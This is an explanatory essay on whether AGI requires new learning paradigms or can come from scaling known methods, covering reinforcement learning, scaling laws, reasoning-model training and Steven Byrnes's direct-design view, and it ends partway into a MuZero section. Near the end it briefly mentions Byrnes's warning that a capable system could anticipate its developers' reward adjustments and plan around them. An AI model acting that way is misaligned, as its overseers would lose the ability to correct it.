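# Whether AGI Requires New Learning Paradigms or Can Be Built from Known Algorithms

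## Learning algorithms, rewards and degrees of novelty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the range of intellectual work people can, including work outside its training. In the 1990s, a small group of researchers pursued it under that name after most of their field had given up on building thinking machines. Some of the world's richest companies now say they aim to build it. In September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Neither offered a definition or a test, so AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) evaluated the model using tests from the research literature.

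Astra and its rivals grew out of large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers that first learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions, reason and use software. Some researchers expect this method to reach AGI with more computing power. Others think that people will have to write a better learning algorithm and give it a goal, that scientists must first work out how the brain learns, or that AGI needs a different kind of model. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "algorithm", "model" and "new paradigm" each have several meanings.

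### A program that learns Pac-Man

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, uses the arcade game Pac-Man to distinguish two procedures that people often confuse. Suppose a programmer wants software that plays Pac-Man well but doesn't want to write the tactics by hand. The programmer can instead write a learning algorithm, which edits a trained model so that its play improves. The trained model takes in the pixels on the screen and outputs moves. Nobody wrote the trained model directly, and possibly nobody can explain why it turns left at a given corner.

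The programmer also chooses the network's architecture, meaning how many layers of artificial neurons it has and how they are connected. Training keeps the architecture fixed and adjusts the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The training signal, here the game score, determines which changes count as improvements. If only the signal changed, from points to seconds survived, the same code would produce a different player, probably one that hides from ghosts and ignores the dots.

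In the essay's analogy to biology, the human genome corresponds to the source code, learning within a lifetime to training, and the way an adult thinks to the trained player. Under this analogy, a call for a new learning algorithm is a call for new source code, and the engineers who write it play the role that evolution played for humans.

### How the weights change

Most modern training uses gradient descent. The program computes a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network did on some examples. It then uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this many thousands of times.

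A language model learns to predict the next word in a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). The network assigns a probability p to each candidate, and the loss is −ln p for the word that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that word a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. Researchers call training on this loss pretraining, since more training usually comes after it. It needs no human labels, because the text supplies the right answer at every position.

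Pac-Man has no such answer key. The program makes a move and points arrive, sometimes much later. Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error for situations like this one. A reward function turns events into numbers, say 10 for an ordinary dot and 50 for one of the large ones. The program learns to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

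G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the next three moves bring 10, 0 and 50 points and later moves bring none, the return is 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 50 = 50.5. With γ close to 0, the large dot two moves further on would add almost nothing to the return.

Since the program cannot know the return in advance, many RL methods learn an estimate of it, V(s), for each situation s. They correct the estimate after every move. If a move brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the temporal-difference error is

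δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the program assigns its current corridor a value of 40. It moves, eats a dot for 10 points and reaches a junction that it values at 50. The error is δ = 10 + 0.9 × 50 − 40 = 15. The move turned out better than estimated, so the algorithm raises V(s) by a fraction of the error. With a step size of 0.1, V(s) goes from 40 to 41.5. The algorithm can also make the same move more likely next time. Over many games, these corrections spread the value of a distant prize back, one situation at a time, to the moves that led to it.

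Some programs also learn a world model, which predicts the next screen after a given move. Planning with such a model is called model-based RL. A program without a world model learns where the ghosts go by trial and error.

### Learning after release

Suppose that training ends and someone redraws the maze. If the weights are frozen, the program plays the new maze using only what it learned on the old one, however many games it loses. If the learning algorithm stays on, the program's thousandth game in the new maze should go better than its first. Continual learning requires this improvement, and it also requires that the program can still play the old maze afterwards.

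Developers generally freeze their language models' weights before release. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe the result as a kind of amnesia that resets the model with every session. A frozen model can still learn from its prompt, and can often play an invented card game if the prompt includes the rules. This is called in-context learning. The weights stay the same, and the new information is held in activations, temporary values that the network computes as it processes the text. The information lasts only as long as the text fits in the context window, the maximum input the model can process at once. Software can store notes outside the model and feed the relevant ones back in, but *Continual Learning*, an essay on this gap, describes that as an illusion of memory and gives the example of a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week.

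Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is learning in the full sense. *Against evolution* gives an example from economics. A model in training encounters two claims that seem to clash, that demand curves usually slope down and that many studies find minimum wages cause no unemployment. Training adjusts the weights until the model has a subtler view that fits both claims, and later learning can build on that view. After release the weights are frozen, so a model that encounters the same two claims has to reconcile them in its activations. This is a different process from training, whereas a person uses the same process in both cases. The essay concludes that freezing the weights makes engineers solve the central problem of AGI twice.

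Kriuk (2026) separately objects, in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, that a human still does part of the adapting by choosing the prompt and deciding what to retrieve. This objection is somewhat weaker now that models search files and write notes for themselves. The argument about solving the problem twice has not weakened, but it concerns which design is more likely to succeed and doesn't prove anything about what is possible.

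### How new is a new paradigm?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, treats whether AGI needs a new paradigm as a question of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. It presents the history of the field as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) from about 2010, the transformer from 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback from 2022, and reasoning models from 2024. A future AGI might share a recent ancestor with today's chatbots or only a remote one. In the essay's interpretation, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects the first AGI to come from within deep learning but not from language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

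The same idea works as a ladder:

| Degree of novelty | In the Pac-Man program | In language models |
|---|---|---|
| More scale | A bigger network plays more games | GPT-2 to GPT-3, with over a hundred times as many weights |
| A new combination of known parts | The existing player gains a world model of a familiar type | Reinforcement learning from human feedback; reasoning models |
| A new algorithm within deep learning | A different architecture, or a different rule for changing weights | The transformer |
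| A new principle outside deep learning | A program that writes explicit rules for the game, tests them and revises them | None among the leading systems |

The transformer's place in this ranking is debatable. Older language models such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network) read one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. In a transformer, each position can draw directly on every earlier one through an operation called attention. Attention was already a few years old when the transformer appeared in 2017, and gradient descent on next-word prediction can train both kinds of network, so one could strictly call the transformer a rearrangement of known parts. It ranks higher here because "algorithm" in this debate usually includes the architecture, and because its effect was so large.

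Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured that effect by training small LSTMs and transformers and comparing the computing power each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms, came from two changes, the move to transformers and a correction to how developers divide computing power between a larger network and more data. Their largest transformer had only about 29 million weights, so the figure for 2023 depends heavily on the extrapolation. If it is even roughly right, "scale or new algorithms" is a poor description of the choice, since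 much of the transformer's advantage appeared only once people scaled it up.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an easier case. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for reinforcement learning (RL) on the language model. Pretraining, preference prediction and RL all existed before anyone combined them to build a chatbot.

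Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are assembled in a similar way. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy describes training them by RL with rewards that a computer can check, for instance on mathematics and coding puzzles. The models learn to break problems down in ways that look to people like reasoning.

Karpathy called this a new major stage of training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asked about the same development on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He replied that he still held the hypothesis he had in 2017, when he wrote a document on the "big blob of compute" that was not specifically about language models. The two remarks don't conflict about how these systems are built, because Karpathy was describing a stage of training, while Amodei was saying that a single explanation has accounted for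 AI's improvement all along.

People who predict the same advance can also disagree about whether it counts as a new paradigm. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They expect AGI to need a standard breakthrough in continual learning and probably no paradigm shift. A critic who expects the same invention, but thinks it important enough to count as a paradigm shift, could fairly say that AGI needs a new paradigm.

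### What counts as AGI

How much novelty AGI requires also depends on how AGI is defined. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions may be answers to different questions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological testing or on the ability to acquire skills did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive for lack of data on whether AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates that the answer can depend on the definition but does not measure how much.

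OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI in economic terms, as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) objects that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that the human could be the best one, an average one or one picked at random. *Pathways to AGI* also cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to 100 billion dollars in profits. An economic test like these doesn't consider how a system learns. A frozen model with a good set of notes would pass if it did enough paid work, and more scale and new combinations of known parts may well be enough to achieve that.

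Frozen models have more difficulty meeting definitions of AGI drawn from human psychology. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they state that they are not measuring economic value. They divide cognition into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, the newest model they tested, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Newer models have surely improved on other abilities, but a system of any size that retains nothing between sessions cannot score above 90 per cent. Under this definition, AGI requires continual learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise lists kinds of learning that an AGI should be capable of, including forming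 concepts, learning from rewards and punishments, and learning by watching others.

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. This definition used to count heavily against language models, because the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of a private set of problems that people find easy. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the goal. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests, without retraining it. This is strong evidence for known methods if in-context learning counts as learning, but not if learning requires lasting change. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove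 AGI.

Some researchers want even less reliance on training data. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn better. By that standard, a model trained on much of the internet does not learn efficiently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google judged such models by their generality instead, arguing in the same article that AGI came years ago with the first large language models because the set of things one could ask of them was open-ended.

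The most demanding definition of AGI comes from *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025), which reserves the term for a system capable of "the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". Fixed tests can hardly establish whether a system meets that definition. Within days of the claims by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Outside experts had not yet confirmed it on 10 September. Even if the proof is correct, it answers a question that mathematicians had already posed, with agreed standards for an answer. To meet the definition, a system would also have to find questions worth asking and notice when its own explanations are wrong, for as long as it runs. This definition leaves much more scope to argue that AGI needs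 a new principle than OpenAI's charter does.

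## The view that known methods suffice at larger scale

The researchers who expect AGI to need the fewest new ideas think today's methods will reach it with enough computing power and data. They accept that engineers will keep improving the details but doubt that anything fundamental is missing.

### An argument from the history of AI

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical part of the case in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He concluded from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, helped by a value function (the V(s) of the Pac-Man example) that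 programs learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems containing hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if computing power were fixed. It nearly is over the course of one project, so adding human knowledge is the quickest way to a better result. But computing power soon becomes much cheaper, and the hand-built knowledge then gets in the way of search and learning, the two methods he named that can use the added power.

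This is advice about what to leave out of a system, and it doesn't single out language models. Someone who invents a better general learning algorithm is also following it. Sutton himself is a critic of language models. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel paraphrased Sutton as objecting that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built practice environments to learn to use Excel.

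Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) turned the historical lesson into a prediction about AGI. OpenAI had just trained GPT-3, which could learn in context, although nobody had designed it to. The essay distinguishes two positions. The strong scaling hypothesis, which implies that known methods suffice, holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. The weak hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, holds that scale is necessary but people must still find the right algorithms, roughly one brain module at a time.

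Dario Amodei's "big blob of compute" hypothesis is close to the strong version. As he recalled it for Patel, his 2017 document listed seven things that matter: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two matters of numerical stability. The hypothesis is that clever techniques beyond these matter little. Because the list includes the objective, the move from predicting text to reinforcement learning does not count against the hypothesis. The list is so broad that almost any success of a large network would fit. The hypothesis would be in doubt if some important ability failed to improve while all seven ingredients did.

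### What a tenfold increase buys

The most precise support comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token (a fragment of text), where the loss on each token is the −ln p from the earlier example. N is the number of parameters (mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69,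 A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, which add to the constant 1.69 for a loss of 1.94. Ten times as many parameters would divide the size penalty by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and ten times as many tokens would divide the data penalty by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The new loss would be 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81.

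That is a drop in loss of only 6 per cent, and it takes about a hundred times as much computing power, because training compute grows with N × D. But it removes half of the loss that scale can remove. Another hundredfold increase in compute would remove about half of the remainder. Anyone who finds the curve encouraging has to believe that the later, smaller improvements matter a great deal.

### From prediction to general ability

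Branwen argued for this view by following a model through its training. He measured the loss in bits per character, where random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers the loss to about 5. Knowing which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and knowing which words go together lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2 a passage can sound human for a few lines. People doing the same prediction task reach about 0.7.

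*The Scaling Hypothesis* attributed the remaining gap between models and people at predicting text to everything that models still got wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether a character who has died is still dead, and who at a dinner party is plotting against whom. A model that predicted text as well as a person in all these cases would have to understand what the person understands, or something equivalent.

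The difficulty is that the loss is an average, so two models with the same loss may reason very differently. In Branwen's own example, a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, and a model could gain as much by memorising more names and dates. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the sceptic observes that models already beat people at predicting the next token. If so, models have passed the human level on average loss, presumably because they know far more about what people tend to write, but they have not become AGI.

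Patel's believer cites evidence that prediction can produce more than memorised phrases. Researchers trained a transformer on written records of Othello games without telling it the rules or showing it a board, then reconstructed the board position from the network's internal activations. Training on computer code also made language models better at reasoning in ordinary language. The sceptic replies that gradient descent, rather than the model, compressed the training data. On this view, Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and a system that merely contains relativity may not be able to come up with the next theory.

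Branwen found the argument from prediction logically sound but not fully convincing by itself. He thought the necessary improvement might require more text than exists, or that networks might spend all their capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 changed his mind because the abilities appeared at an affordable scale. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, from the same period, instead predicted that bigger models would produce text that only sounded like abstract reasoning, and that little would come of it. Later results in mathematics are strong evidence against this prediction, although the models that achieved them were trained with reinforcement learning as well as being larger.

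### The supply of text

By the formula above, each step needs ten times as much data as the last. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, two steps require 140 trillion and three require 1,400 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens. Patel's sceptic extrapolated instead from the computing power that a model might need to write a sound scientific paper, and found the available data short by a factor of 100,000. He warned that people hear "five orders of magnitude" and imagine that a couple of efficiency gains could close the gap.

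The believer answers that models can make their own data. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts. A developer can reward the one success, which makes the next success more likely, and move on to harder problems as the success rate rises. Writing in December 2023, Patel thought that scaling would fail if nothing like this worked. His sceptic pointed out that nobody had yet shown RL increasing a model's underlying abilities. Reasoning models arrived in 2024.

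### Pretraining, then problems with checkable answers

The current recipe begins with pretraining because reinforcement learning (RL) rewards successes, so the model must already succeed sometimes. Before RL, some developers add a stage called mid-training, which bridges pretraining and RL, or fine-tune the model on worked solutions.

Take a mathematics problem whose answer is 204. The model writes 16 attempts, each a long series of intermediate steps ending in an answer. A program called a verifier compares each answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Suppose four attempts match, so that the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turns each reward into an advantage:

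advantage = (reward − average) / standard deviation

Successful attempts get 1.73 and failed ones −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, then takes another problem. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the code against tests. Nobody has to grade the intermediate steps, or even know how to solve the problem, as long as the answer can be checked.

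RLHF depended on people's preferences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives freedom from such subjective labels as one reason RL became central to reasoning models. The computing power used for RL grew quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL for its model R1-Zero, only 3.75 per cent of the computing power used for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its RL computing power more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

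The recipe depends on tasks that a program can grade. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability". Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental uncertainty concerned tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was almost certain of a path to those too, because he already saw skills transfer to them from checkable tasks. He expects RL to generalise as developers widen the range of tasks, and compared this with the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly, and generalisation came when GPT-2 learned from a wide range of internet text.

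Open experiments show that transfer is uneven when training covers a narrow range of tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. This fits Amodei's comparison with GPT-1 but does not yet confirm what he expects to come next.

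### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

If RL only brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, the supply of text may still limit what pretraining and RL can achieve together. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems with 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

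A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves each problem on 5 per cent of attempts, so it will almost certainly solve both within 128 attempts. After RL, it solves one problem on 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. Its average score on one attempt has risen from 5 per cent to 30 per cent, but its score on 128 attempts has fallen from nearly 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

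Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues checked the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On one test, the original model had answered 25 very hard questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. They concluded that current RL makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

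Several groups disputed this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that measure, an RL-trained model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Cheng and colleagues cite another experiment, ProRL, as evidence that longer training can widen the range of problems a model solves.

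Cheng and colleagues' own results, from October 2026, reconcile some of the conflict. The most common pattern was the one Yue and colleagues had found, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by strategy. After RL, the model used fewer strategies per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, yet 12.7 per cent of its solutions used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies might have appeared if the original model had made more attempts. Their mathematical analysis shows that RL can widen coverage simply by making rare strategies common.

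The change RL makes to a model can be very small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose score on 120 competition problems RL had raised from 10 to 19.3 per cent. They let the original model write the solutions but substituted the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, about 4 per cent of the time. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. Forcing the original model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35 per cent. Over 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4 per cent, so the mixture had kept much of the original model's variety.

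Another obstacle is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average and every advantage is zero. Plain RL therefore cannot use the problems just beyond a model's reach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) got around this by showing the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability before each of three rounds of RL. Across five small models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by half a point. However, the new ideas came from the teacher. A company training the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to fill that role, so it would have to use people or search.

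Pretraining also matters here. In a controlled experiment, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, with the same computing power, mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent on hard, unfamiliar problems.

These experiments used small open models, and they don't establish that RL can't take a model beyond what it could do after pretraining. Greater reliability can bring new problems within reach. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the original model gets each step right one time in five. It will complete the proof about once in ten million attempts. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, the model will complete the proof about one time in three, without learning any new steps. These studies have not clearly shown that RL can produce a step that the pretrained model would never have tried.

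### How far more RL goes

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns to RL. For a fixed model and fixed training problems, they found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as computing power C grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power that gives half of the possible gain, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. If b is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91 per cent of the possible gain and a hundred times C_mid gives 99 per cent. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, its forecast closely matched the second half.

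The ceiling counts less against this view because it can be raised. Using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and precision is the kind of unglamorous factor on Amodei's list. A larger model also raised it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the larger model matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing power. Khatri and colleagues built their best recipe entirely from existing methods.

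Amodei says that performance on many RL tasks rises in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The middle of an S-curve looks the same, so performance could still level off later. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a logarithmic curve and an S-curve to the early part of their training runs. How well each curve predicted the rest depended on the training problems and the test.

### The record since 2023

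The measured gains of the past few years are the strongest evidence for this view. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them at the launch in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Between the two results, in June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath as a whole and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the first score, but even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

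METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes, and reported that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The trend is therefore clear only up to early 2026.

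Neither record isolates the effect of scale, because developers also improved training methods, let models reason for longer and gave them tools. Both support the broader claim that methods known by 2024 could still produce large gains, but both consist mainly of tasks that a program can grade, where those methods should work best.

### Why many researchers still doubt it

In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before most of the gains in mathematics, and some may have taken "current approaches" to mean pretraining alone. But a respondent could accept every result above and give the same answer today, because mathematics tests and time horizons do not measure whether a system keeps learning or copes with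 goals nobody has specified.

Two of the best-known doubters of this view, Yann LeCun and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, helped build the methods. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Sutskever saying that the years of scaling have given way to a new "age of research". It reports little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Much of the doubt concerns how much more experience models need than people do. Amodei concedes that this difference is a puzzle but guesses that it will not matter.

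*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that progress could continue even if language models stall. In the past, it says, new paradigms arrived when an old method stopped turning computing power into results, and scaling then continued with the new method. Large companies would try the many alternatives that researchers have already proposed, with enormous computing resources ready for whichever one worked. The essay says this might take only months. In that case, however, the claim that known methods suffice would have failed, and the forecast would depend on one of those proposals being good enough.

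## The view that people can design the learner and its reward directly

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, doubts that today's language models will grow into AGI, but he thinks people can write an algorithm that will. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he predicted that engineers would design a general learning algorithm whose workings they understand, write its reward function, and let it learn the rest. This approach can be called direct design.

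The algorithm Byrnes has in mind is a form of model-based RL that he says nobody has invented yet. The direct-design view is therefore that the missing algorithm is simple enough for people to find and understand, not that today's algorithms suffice.

### Engineers in evolution's place

If source code takes the place of the genome and engineers take the place of evolution, the code can be short compared with what the system ends up knowing. Nobody inherits tax law or the rules of chess, and the engineers wouldn't have to write those down either. (How much useful knowledge people do inherit is a matter of dispute.)

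Byrnes compares two ways people might create software that runs something like the brain's learning algorithm. In one, an automated search finds the learner and its rewards together, entangled in a black box that the programmers can't interpret. In the other, people work out how the learner should operate, then write, test and fix it themselves. He thinks the second is much more likely, partly because engineers have usually worked that way. The Wright brothers, for example, took ideas from soaring birds but designed their aircraft themselves rather than using an evolutionary search.

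Byrnes's other reason is that a learning algorithm rests on a few general principles, such as that things seen once will probably turn up again and that large things consist of smaller ones, so he thinks people can design one themselves. An image classifier, by contrast, has to capture the shapes and colours of trucks and everything else in its pictures, which is hopelessly complicated to write by hand, so people let training do it.

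The argument is plausible, but a simple algorithm can still be very hard to find. The transformer's central operation fits on one line, yet the field took decades to arrive at it. The Wright brothers could also watch birds glide, whereas researchers can't watch a brain's learning rule at work in the same way.

Byrnes thinks an AGI will need several parts that do different kinds of calculation, including prediction, reinforcement learning, the replay of old experiences and the storage of ready-made answers, rather than a single elegant formula. He cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as a precedent. It combined imitation of human games, temporal-difference learning, attention and several other techniques. People wrote all of them and left at most some numerical settings to automated tuning.

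The learner would also keep learning while in use. Byrnes imagines asking an AGI a question that takes it ten seconds to answer, where what it learns in the first five seconds is essential to its thinking in the next five. This is a stricter requirement than updating a model's weights every night, because the system has to learn as part of solving a problem.

Byrnes expects engineers designing the rewards to ignore most of what the brain does, since an AGI has no heartbeat to regulate and no use for an instinctive fear of spiders. They would start with an easy, obvious reward function, see what the system did, and adjust. Byrnes is predicting this approach rather than recommending it. He thinks nobody yet knows how to choose a reward that would make a capable system care about people, and he has since warned that trial and error will fail once a system can anticipate the adjustments and plan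 around them.

### Why nobody has done it yet

Nobody has yet built AGI by combining a legible learning algorithm with a legible reward function, which might suggest that the two aren't enough. Byrnes answers that the necessary learning algorithm hasn't been invented yet, just as nobody had built GPT-3 in 2015 because the transformer didn't exist. He expects future learning algorithms to improve on the transformer as it improved on earlier ones.

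He also counts GPT-3 as evidence for his view. It acquired a good deal of common sense about the world from a simple learning algorithm and an even simpler objective, predicting the next word. Before that result, it was reasonable to think that no algorithm a person could understand would do this.

Evolution took billions of years to produce a technological civilisation, which raises a similar puzzle. Byrnes replies that a learning algorithm capable of general intelligence may not reach it, because the outcome also depends on the rewards, the size of the system and its surroundings. Early humans had little reason to start sharing ideas or listening to them while nobody else was doing either, whereas an AGI would have libraries to learn from at the start.

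These answers remove an objection but add little positive support, since "nobody has invented it yet" would be just as good a reply in 2050. The essay's subsidiary claim that reasoning needs no special machinery has fared well. Byrnes argued that an RL algorithm can learn a chain of thoughts the same way it learns a sequence of moves, and reasoning models fit that description. But their chains come from pretrained transformers, the kind of system he expected to fall short, so the same result supports the case for scaling at least as much.

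### The loop inside MuZero

The nearest working example of such a learner is MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero used the rules of each board game to look ahead, but MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules from its own play.

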